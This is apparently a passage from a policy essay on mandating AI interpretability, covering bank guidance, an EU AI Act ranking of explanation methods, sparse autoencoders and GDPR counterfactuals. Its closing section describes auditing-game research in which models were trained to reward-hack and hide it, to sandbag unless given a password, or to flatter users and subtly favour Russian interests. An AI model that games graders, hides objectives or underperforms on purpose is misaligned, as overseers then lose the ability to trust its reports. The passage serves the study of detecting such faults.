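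Firms tend to use the same few methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which UK financial firms most often reported using SHAP and feature importance, a ranking of how much a model relies on each input. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box*, an article for business readers, describes SHAP and LIME as becoming standard in the systems companies build to comply with the AI Act. The article is weak evidence because it gives the Act's deadline as June 2026, when the deadline was August 2026 before it was postponed.

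SHAP may be popular for reasons unrelated to regulators. It is free, it works with any model, and Krishna and colleagues found that many data scientists like its theory. A survey of which methods people use cannot show whether any firm wanted a different method but gave it up because defending it was too much trouble.

### Bank guidance that named no method

For 15 years, US banks worked from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The agencies asked banks to have independent staff check that a model's design was sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. The guidance predated LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Because it set out principles rather than prescribing explanation tools, banks could adopt new ones without waiting for an amendment.

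Banks still built their routines around the model risk management guidance. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that banks and their service providers relied on it heavily. When the agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, banks' policies and validation standards still referred to the old text, as pointed out by KDOA (2026), a firm that sells advice on updating them.

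A template can outlast the rules it was based on. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026) is a form with fifteen requirements, one of them "explainability documentation". The company still treats SR 11-7 as the "foundational framework" and the new guidance as a supplement about AI, although the new guidance replaced SR 11-7. The form names no explanation method, so it does not favour SHAP.

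The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2026. It lists "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as possible checks on a model's design when examining its theory is less practical, but it names no particular interpretability measure. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

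A text like this is unlikely to make one method standard by itself. But KDOA observes that a principles-based standard "removes the cover of a checklist". A bank must then defend each of its choices, because it can't show that it did what examiners asked by pointing to a completed list. Cautious banks may therefore look for a widely recognised method to cite, and the pressure for a standard toolkit would then come from the banks.

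The agencies left out generative AI (which includes large language models) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), saying that both are new and changing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this as a sign that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. The machine-learning models that lenders use for credit decisions remain covered.

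Banks welcomed the change. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) quotes the president of the American Bankers Association, who said, without giving figures, that uncertainty caused by the old guidance had hurt banks' ability to innovate. In 2021, when the agencies asked for information about machine learning, the trade press article *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported that some dealers feared the request could lead to rules that would stifle new models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies now plan another request, which will cover generative and agentic AI. The Financial Express notes that such a request creates no rules but helps agencies decide whether to act.

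Official documents can stay in force for a long time. The bulletin that withdrew the 2011 guidance also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

### Ranking methods by their fit with the law

Companies that want an explanation method to cite can now consult a ranking. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods against the Act's provisions on explaining decisions, on instructions and human oversight, and on technical documentation. They wanted to help practitioners, especially in smaller companies, who struggle to tell which methods support compliance.

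They first rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only inputs that really influenced the output and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then revised all of them using the published literature. Next, a legal expert among them decided which properties each provision requires. They grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and calculated

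w = Σ λ_s × score_s / Σ λ_s

for each group. Here score_s is the rating for property s divided by 5, and λ_s is 1 if the law makes the property mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the law requires it only in part. A method's score for a provision is the average of w over the groups that the provision covers.

SHAP came first for all three sets of provisions, with 0.80, 0.84 and 0.76. These are the results of the formula for Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision. Anchors is a method that looks for a short if-then rule behind a decision, and RuleSHAP combines such rules with SHAP:

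| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ranking is sensible in some ways. It gives weight to faithfulness, and it puts LIME last, which fits the results on complex credit models. Sovrano and colleagues also caution that the scores do not prove compliance.

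SHAP's lead depends on its perfect mark for faithfulness, which applies to exact SHAP values. For many models these take too long to compute, so firms use approximations such as KernelSHAP, which Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge can be less faithful. If an approximation earned 3 instead of 5 on the two faithfulness properties, SHAP's overall score would fall to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they varied the legal weights λ, but they did not vary the ratings, which depend most on judgement.

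The selection also favours established methods. Sovrano and colleagues started with more than 100 methods from 30 surveys and concentrated on those that at least 10 of the surveys cited, which excluded about 91% of them. If companies choose from the ranking and researchers then write about what companies use, the same methods will keep qualifying. Sovrano and colleagues designed the framework so that others can add new methods, but someone must first rate each one once.

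### Banks begin to look inside models

Sovrano and colleagues considered only methods that work on any model without using its internals. These methods are less useful for a language model with billions of parameters, and some people in finance have begun to try mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ashkan Golgoon and two co-authors, who used activation patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that mattered for spotting possible violations of fair lending law. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far simpler than the models banks would deploy today. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

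Because the US agencies left language models out of their guidance, these banks are free to choose their tools, but their choices could influence later rules. When the agencies ask banks what they do, the banks with a working system will have the most to describe, and officials may make that system the standard for other banks.

### The rise and decline of sparse autoencoders

Methods for studying models' internals have changed much faster than any of these documents. In September and October 2023, for example, two groups showed that sparse autoencoders could break a small language model's activations into features that people could name. One group, at Anthropic, extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including features for legal language and DNA sequences.

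By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in May. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in June. At the end of July Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The team reported using about 15% as much computing as it took to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

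In March 2025 the DeepMind team published negative results from a test of whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A simple probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. One that combined about 20 features could fit the training examples but did worse than the simple probe on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

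The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still thought the method could help researchers who did not know in advance what they were looking for. That exception is relevant to hidden objectives, because researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they have none for an objective they do not suspect.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and several colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to picking problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks with clear results, and trying the simplest method first. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition in an essay the same month. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2 that month, with new autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, so other researchers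 could keep using a method that the team had made a lower priority.

Researchers now treat sparse autoencoders as one tool among several, with known faults. The faults Barez and colleagues list are features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, absorption, and sets of features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. They also cover newer related methods, including transcoders, which imitate the computation in part of a model instead of rebuilding its activations, and crosscoders, which find features shared by several layers. They count the pragmatic and ambitious programmes among six current approaches to interpretability and describe the field's standards as still evolving.

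### What a rule written in 2024 would have fixed

If an official had asked the leading laboratories in August 2024 which method a law should require, they would naturally have suggested sparse autoencoders, which three of the largest developers had just applied to their own models. The official might then have required each developer to train an autoencoder on its main model, describe the features automatically, reach an average interpretability score of 0.8, and report any active feature related to deception.

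Seven months later, the DeepMind team would have had to keep training autoencoders for the filing, even though it had found that a simple probe was better at one of the jobs safety staff most need done. The rule would also have locked in a score on which models with random weights can match trained ones, as Heap and colleagues reported. A rule that named simple probes would have held up better, at least for detecting harmful requests, but probes were older and less exciting, and the official had little reason to choose them.

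The EU avoided this mistake in its 2024 AI Act by not naming a method. It left the detail to technical standards, which take a long time to write. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for them by the end of April 2025, about 23 months later. If it had requested a standard on sparse autoencoders in October 2023 with the same amount of time, the standard would have been due in September 2025, six months after the DeepMind team changed its priorities.

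### Pollution standards based on technology

Environmental regulators have long dealt with this problem. Under a technology-based standard, officials base the limit on how clean a plant can be with good existing equipment. The plant can usually meet the limit however it likes, but the safest way to comply is to use the equipment officials had in mind.

The regulation of sulphur dioxide from US coal plants is a well-studied case. A 1971 rule limited how much a new plant could emit per unit of heat, which it could meet by burning coal with less sulphur. A stricter 1979 rule required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur, whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur out of the exhaust gas. In 1990 Congress set up a trading system in which existing plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could meet the limit however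 they wanted.

In a 2003 paper, the economist David Popp compared scrubber patents with the performance of the plants that used scrubbers. Inventors were, if anything, more active before 1990 than after. But their inventions mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, since a plant gained nothing by removing more sulphur than the rule required. After 1990, when each ton removed saved a permit, new inventions also made scrubbers remove more of the sulphur. In a 2005 study of the same industry, Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell concluded that regulation, and even the expectation of it, had encouraged invention more than public spending on research had.

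Technology-based standards directed innovation towards cheaper compliance, but the evidence does not show that they stopped it. A rule requiring sparse autoencoders would probably have a similar effect, with companies finding ways to train them faster and label their features more cheaply. Those would be real inventions, but they would not necessarily help the regulator understand the models any better.

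Congress's solution for sulphur is harder to copy for frontier AI. Officials could stop requiring particular equipment because they could measure the sulphur leaving a plant's chimney. An AI regulator cannot measure how well a developer understands its model or count the model's hidden objectives, so it cannot let developers use any method and check the result. It therefore has a stronger reason to specify a method than environmental officials had, even though the methods are less settled.

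Regular review could limit the damage from a fixed toolkit if it happens often enough. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for new plants at least every eight years. The DeepMind team shifted its priorities away from sparse autoencoders about 18 months after their first results on language models.

### The case for common standards

Without common standards, a regulator would have trouble using the evidence. Miller and colleagues found that researchers test circuits in different ways. If one developer filed a circuit score of 87% and another filed 95%, the regulator could not tell whether the second circuit was better or the second test was easier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues raise the same problem in finance, which has no universally accepted way to check whether an explanation is correct or complete.

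Auditors from outside the field need standards too. For example, they would probably not notice that a study had used only one kind of altered prompt unless they had a guideline for checking this. Lan and colleagues worry that studies of uncertain quality will overwhelm the field if experts do not write such guidelines.

A standard can set what researchers must report without specifying a method. Lan and colleagues cite, among other precedents, the rules that biologists agreed on in 2001 for microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The rules listed the minimum information a study must report so that others could interpret and repeat it. They did not prescribe which devices to use or what result to obtain. When many researchers later moved to gene sequencing, biologists wrote a similar list for that technique.

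A regulator could likewise require developers to report which methods they tried, the settings, the test cases and the negative results. Those requirements would have applied to sparse autoencoders in 2024 and would apply equally to transcoders now. But they would not define how good the evidence must be for a licence, and an official making that decision will want something more specific.

### Guidelines under continuous revision

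Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would continuously review interpretability work and write guidelines together, as on Wikipedia. They argue that much of the field's practical knowledge is hard to find because researchers share it in forum comments, chat servers and private messages. They give the example of the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name. A later researcher retested it with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but posted the result in a forum comment, where an auditor who read only the published paper would probably never see it.

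On the proposed site, someone could open a page recommending a test for circuits and cite the experiments behind it. Others could post evidence against it, including results too small for a paper. Auditors who wanted an official set of guidelines would choose from these pages, and could see when the evidence behind a guideline changed. The site would also record what each claim depends on, so that if researchers refuted a result, everyone following the claims built on it would get a warning.

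This work currently earns little credit, so to persuade people to do it, the site would give reviewers a public record of their contributions, as programmers have on code-sharing sites. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal, and they want researchers to test them in practice before anyone trusts them.

Official bodies work slowly. In 2025 the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, after several years of drafting. It describes goals and approaches but sets no pass mark. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the AI Act's standards, missed their April 2025 deadline, which helped delay the duties on high-risk systems. In banking, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list a Canadian draft on model risk from November 2023 that was still unfinished when they wrote almost two years later.

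Waiting for the next edition of an official document would be slow, as Lan and colleagues point out, partly because national bodies comment and vote on drafts. That process gives affected firms and other groups a chance to object, and a fast website would offer less of this protection. Lan and colleagues say open debate would keep guidelines out of the hands of "potentially corruptible authorities". But if a licence depended on a guideline, developers would have a strong reason to join the debate and argue for tests their models pass. They employ many of the experts and have the best access to the largest models, so they could also supply much of the evidence. Companies can influence official committees too, but a committee at least has fixed members and a record of votes.

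The proposal is also untested. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the site has no users yet and that they have not decided who would govern the guidelines or how to enforce them.

A rule that changes continuously also causes a legal problem, because a developer needs to know which version applies to its filing. US federal agencies can write only a particular edition of an outside document into their regulations, and later revisions do not count until the agency approves them. A regulator could deal with this by adopting a dated copy of the community's guidelines every year and applying the copy in force on the filing date.

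It could also make each recommended method expire unless officials renewed it. Renewal might become a formality, since vendors and developers who had invested money in a method would lobby to keep it. But supporters of the method would have to justify keeping it, instead of a firm having to justify using a different one. If a list adopted in August 2024 had recommended sparse autoencoders for two years, officials would have had to decide in August 2026 whether to renew that recommendation, with the DeepMind team's results available to them.

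## Where research effort goes under a mandate

A weak method is likely to stay on an approved list longer if the researchers who could discredit it are busy using it to prepare filings.

Researchers could lose time to writing reports for regulators. They could also choose topics because a law has made them useful, or keep their topics but start judging methods by whether a regulator would accept the results. A company's staffing records would show the lost hours, but a change of topic or standard would be harder to spot because the researchers would still be publishing.

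### Hours spent on filings

Suppose a developer employs 20 interpretability researchers and universities employ another 30. Complying with a new rule takes up a quarter of the time of the researchers at the developer, so it needs 27 people to do as much research as before (27 × 0.75 is about 20). If it hires the extra seven from universities, its own research is unchanged, but the field now has the equivalent of about 43 people doing research full-time instead of 50.

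If the seven come from other fields, the total stays at 50. If the rule makes interpretability important enough to the business that the developer hires 15 people from other fields, the total rises to about 56. The outcome depends on where the new staff come from, how long the filings take, and whether researchers stop once a filing is adequate. A team rewarded for its score may keep polishing, as in the earlier example of analysis and presentation.

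### An explanation designed around data protection law

Data protection law is the best case for studying how a legal duty affects which topics researchers choose. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. In between, legal scholars argued over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, concluded that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears only once in the regulation, in a non-binding recital. They also saw practical obstacles, because complex models are hard to explain, most people would learn little from a technical account, and companies want to protect their trade secrets.

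"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" proposes that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. It argues that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. For example, a lender could tell a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can use this counterfactual explanation without knowing anything about the model.

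To find one, software searches for an altered record x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, f is the model's prediction and y′ is the result the person wanted. The first term is small when the altered record gets that result, and the second is small when the altered record is close to the real one. The software raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

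d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for item k and the middle value. Dividing by it puts items with different units, such as pounds and years, on a similar scale. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two items, which are easier to understand.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam. A predicted grade of 0 was average. The software had to find what would have given each student an average prediction, first with a simple unweighted distance and then with the weighted one above. These are the results for two students:

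| Student | Predicted grade | Change found with unweighted distance | Change found with weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, GPA 3.3, exam 28.0 | −0.77 | GPA 5.3, exam 28.9, white | Exam 33.5, white |
| White, GPA 2.7, exam 18.3 | −0.57 | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6 | Exam 34.9 |

The unweighted distance led to absurd advice because GPA covers a much smaller range than the exam score, so changing it added little to the distance. With the weighted distance, the software did not change GPA, but it still changed the Black student's race. This showed, without anyone interpreting the network's 941 weights, that its prediction depended on race.

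The software never produced a counterfactual that changed a white student's race, although the same network evaluated all the students. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They recommend statistical analysis of many decisions to find systematic bias.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" lists a "reduced regulatory burden" among the advantages of counterfactual explanations. It argues that a law requiring companies to convey a model's internal logic to ordinary people could rule out many standard machine-learning methods, whereas counterfactuals are simple to compute. This kind of law-driven research probably saves staff time. It also gives a company a way to explain its decisions without learning anything more about how its model works.

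Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to provide counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including partly automated ones, which was more than they thought the GDPR required. They also wrote that research into models' inner workings was very important and should continue, so it would be unfair to call their method a loophole.

### What followed the 2017 paper

A large literature followed. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, reports that most of the papers it covers credit Wachter and colleagues with starting the discussion. It lists legal requirements as one inspiration for these papers, along with a wider interest in fairness and accountability. Researchers were still working on the method in early 2026, when *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual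 and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) appeared.

UK universities had their own reason to encourage such work, because the REF, the national assessment of university research, gives them credit for influencing law and business. One case study submitted to the REF lists the 2017 paper among the research behind an impact outside academia. A researcher who designs a method with a law in mind can therefore benefit even if no regulator ever requires the method.

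The Court of Justice has since suggested, in Case C-203/22, a kind of explanation that resembles a counterfactual. But it also required firms to explain the procedure they actually applied, and a counterfactual reveals little about that procedure. Companies that adopted counterfactuals because the GDPR seemed to require so little may now need to explain more.

It is hard to say how much other research the counterfactual literature displaced. Researchers were already using part of the technique to fool classifiers by making small changes to images, and Wachter and colleagues describe one version of this as a counterfactual by another name. Some researchers who turned to explaining loan decisions might otherwise have continued that work, which was also not about faithful explanation.

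### How far the law motivated explainability research

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) analysed the keywords of papers in the research database Scopus. It found a shift towards explainable AI around 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. Most of the papers on counterfactual explanations dated from 2019 or later. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of studies that tested explanations on people, found that the core papers often mention the GDPR. It suggests that the debate over a right to explanation significantly influenced the move towards explainability.

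But other things changed at about the same time. In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA issued a funding call that opened the first research programme in "explainable AI", according to *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023). The funding was public and carried no legal duty. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, attributes the growth mainly to the popularity of machine learning, particularly deep learning. Researchers also often mention a law in an introduction to show that their topic matters, though they may have chosen it for other reasons.

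Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and found that the subject was spreading into fields outside computer science. His data cover the literature's size, citations and collaborations, but not researchers' reasons for choosing the topic. Judging by these studies together, the GDPR probably helped counterfactual explanations become popular, but nobody can tell from these counts how much explainability research exists because of it.

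The balance of topics may also have shifted. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues described machine-learning researchers as mainly concerned with debugging and with approximations that programmers could use. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) described two cultures in the field. One produces explanations for a model's users and is concerned with values such as fairness, ethics and trust, while the other uses explanations to examine models and find their faults. Biecek and Samek regard the second as relatively untapped, according to *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025). These descriptions fit the idea that effort moved from finding faults to reassuring people, but both are impressions, not based on counts of researchers or hours.

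If legal duties to the public had directed the field, more researchers would presumably have checked whether the public understood their explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that only 128 (0.7%) included any study with people. Many of the others were probably never meant for the public, so this figure exaggerates the neglect. Still, the law seems to have influenced how researchers justified their work more than how they tested it.

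### Methods judged by lawyers

Some recent work evaluates explanation methods against the law, as Sovrano and colleagues did in their ranking for the AI Act. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company directors. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and other methods to find out what legal experts expect from explanations under the GDPR and whether they think the explanations comply.

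Asking lawyers to evaluate explanations is sensible if lawyers will use them. A faithful explanation won't help anyone contest a decision if the court can't follow it. But researchers may treat lawyers' approval as a sign of general quality. Revising a method in response to lawyers' reactions would make its explanations more plausible, and researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the explanations were still faithful.

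Legal scholars do much of the writing on these duties. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, notes that significant research effort has gone into the legal status of explainability, and that the main dispute is still whether a right to explanation exists. Few people in that dispute would otherwise have studied model circuits, so counting papers on explanation and law would greatly overstate how many researchers the law had drawn away from studying models.

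Law can also bring in research funding. A UK research programme on governance and regulation helped to fund *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which examines what explainable AI researchers can learn from the AI Act. That money might not have gone to research on models' internals otherwise, so the paper may have taken nothing from the technical field except its authors' time.

### The path Rudin says researchers neglected

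*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument against the field's direction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urges researchers to build models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

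She gives the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

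Rudin adds that people make mistakes when they type in COMPAS's factors. If they get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error, whereas a judge can check three rules by hand.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered a model that people could read directly, and it won one of the prizes. She reports that it predicted defaults as well as the opaque models did. But in Blattner and Spiess's tests, the complex model predicted defaults somewhat better than the simple one.

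Rudin gives several reasons for the neglect of readable models, and most have nothing to do with regulation. Many researchers believe that a readable model must be less accurate, and DARPA's 2016 funding call illustrated this belief with a chart based on no data. Universities train students more in deep learning than in building readable models, and readable models are often harder to build. Companies can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, claims that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

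She criticises the GDPR for requiring only an explanation, without making clear whether it must be accurate, complete or faithful. On this account, the law gave researchers no reason to choose readable models, though it did not push them away from such models either. She also thinks counterfactuals are inadequate for high-stakes decisions. The best advice for refused applicants is the change they would find easiest, and the lender doesn't know whether that is saving £5,000 or getting a better-paid job.

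Rudin suggests two mandates that would direct effort differently. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. A company could game the weaker rule by building a poor readable model for comparison. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but also notes that machine-learning researchers already tend to put less effort into tuning the methods they compare against their own.

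Neither mandate would do much for frontier AI at present. The ban would allow every frontier model, since no readable model is as capable as any of them. The reporting rule would at least show how far behind the readable models are. Researchers who build sparse language models would then have a published gap to close, and regulators would know if it became small enough for the ban to matter.

### What nobody has measured at frontier developers

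Comparing the share of interpretability researchers' hours spent on filings before and after a rule takes effect would directly measure diversion at AI companies. No such rule is in force for frontier developers, so that comparison isn't possible. The evidence on data protection is also indirect, since it covers papers and keywords but not working time.

The Federation of American Scientists memo and *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) both argue for more public investment in interpretability, but neither estimates how many people work on it, what developers spend on it or what a filing would cost. The memo even suggests that it may be necessary to find out first which companies do enough interpretability work. Until someone collects these numbers, any claim that a mandate would take up a tenth or a half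 of the field's capacity is a guess.

### How a mandate could add to research

One argument for a mandate is that it would give developers a commercial reason to fund interpretability research. According to the Federation's memo, the US government's strategic priorities for AI research are meant to cover risky work that industry may neglect because it brings no immediate commercial return. Interpretability partly fits that description, since developers can sell models nobody understands. They could not do so if a mandate required evidence about a model's internals before sale.

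The memo proposes gentler measures, including grants, prizes, tax credits, a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing, and promises to buy interpretability tools before anyone has built them. Most of these would create demand without a pass mark, so they offer some of the benefit of a mandate with less pressure to game a score. The exception is the purchasing preference, which needs a ranking that developers could game.

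A mandate could also give researchers access to models. Bau and colleagues reported in March 2025 that researchers studying the workings of "reasoning" models, which write out long deductions before answering, were concentrating on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights. Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's earlier reasoning models better, but outsiders could not examine their internals. Access had already influenced which models researchers studied, without a mandate.

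Their remedy, the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers run their code beside a model on secure computers, where they can examine and change its internal calculations but cannot copy its weights. A regulator that checked filings by rerunning the developer's code, as in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, would need a similar system. If the regulator let independent researchers use that system between filings, the mandate would give them access to models they cannot study now.

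Bau and colleagues have a stake in these recommendations. David Bau directs the Fabric, which they recommend the government fund, and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Their account of the access problem is still credible, because most interpretability methods need a model's weights or activations.

A requirement might also improve research that currently has little practical effect. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame the field's incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers for new methods without asking how the methods can be used, and reviewers may dismiss practical work as engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

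Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability partly by the decisions it makes possible. They ask how precisely a paper describes an action and how well it tests that action. In one of their examples, robotics researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's performance and removed the harmful ones. The robot then achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data. This result would be difficult to fake because the robot would have to perform well.

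A regulator could borrow this standard and ask a developer what it changed because of its interpretability findings, and whether the change worked. That would reward engineers for finding and fixing faults, rather than for getting a probe's score above a pass mark. The regulator would need to apply the standard carefully, because granting a licence is also a decision, and a misleading filing could count as having made it possible. The evidence would have to show that the model improved, and someone other than the developer would have to check it.

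Orgad and colleagues do not claim that all research should meet this standard, and they value exploratory work that may lead to applications later. They briefly mention that policymakers' compliance requirements may push developers to fix problems, but offer no evidence. Their argument shows that research incentives were already poor without a mandate, but not that a legal requirement would improve them. The poor incentives weaken the assumption that researchers left alone would concentrate on faithful explanations.

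### What would tell the two views apart

Larger research budgets would not show that a mandate had improved interpretability, because a developer could spend all the new money on making its filings cheaper to produce, much as inventors first made power-plant scrubbers cheaper to run. A fall in one kind of research would not show that the mandate had drawn effort away from it, because researchers might have dropped the topic for other reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority without any mandate.

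A better test would measure how well people understand models, and its results would not count towards a licence. Each year, an independent body could plant new faults in models and ask teams to find them with interpretability tools. The body would invite developers covered by the rule, developers outside it and university groups, and give them all the same access. It would record how many researchers each team employed, where new staff came from and how many hours the team spent on filings.

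Suppose that before the rule every group finds about 4 in 10 planted faults. If three years later the covered developers find 7 in 10, developers outside the rule find 5, and universities have kept their staff, the mandate has probably added to research. If the covered developers still find 4 but their filing scores have risen, and many of their new staff came from universities, the mandate has probably diverted research effort. The usual weakness of planted faults would affect every group.

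The comparison could still understate the benefits of a mandate. If covered developers published better tools, the other teams would use them and improve too, and the gap between the groups would shrink. The body would therefore need to trace which tools the successful teams used and who had paid for them. It would also have to start well before the rule took effect, to distinguish changes caused by the mandate from those already under way.

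## Evidence that is harder to game

An independent body could run blind auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. The auditors succeed only by identifying the fault, so they gain nothing from choosing a flattering method or inflating a faithfulness score.

### Auditing games with human teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known auditing game in 2025. Amodei cites it as a success for interpretability, as do Seth and Sankarapu. The researchers trained a language model to give whatever answers it expected automated graders to score highly, and to hide this when questioned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team had neither the tools nor the training data. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues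 (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

That game had no innocent models, so it could not show how often the teams would raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included some innocent models. Sandbagging means performing badly on purpose to hide an ability. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The rest performed normally but had odd, harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors had to say which models were sandbagging and support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

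The auditors misjudged most of the models, accusing innocent ones and missing a guilty one. Probes gave better leads than reading the models' answers, but some of the models' harmless habits also set them off. The auditors did somewhat better once they could train the models further, because a single correct example was enough to bring out a hidden ability, but the training sometimes improved innocent models too.

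A regulator could use such games to decide which tools and auditors to trust. A developer could no longer support a weak tool with a score it had designed itself. But a game tests the tool on a fault that someone else planted, and the developer could still use a good tool carelessly on its own product.

### What the AuditBench models showed

Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, and used an AI agent as the auditor. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of training to stop each model confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

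The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool and finished with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
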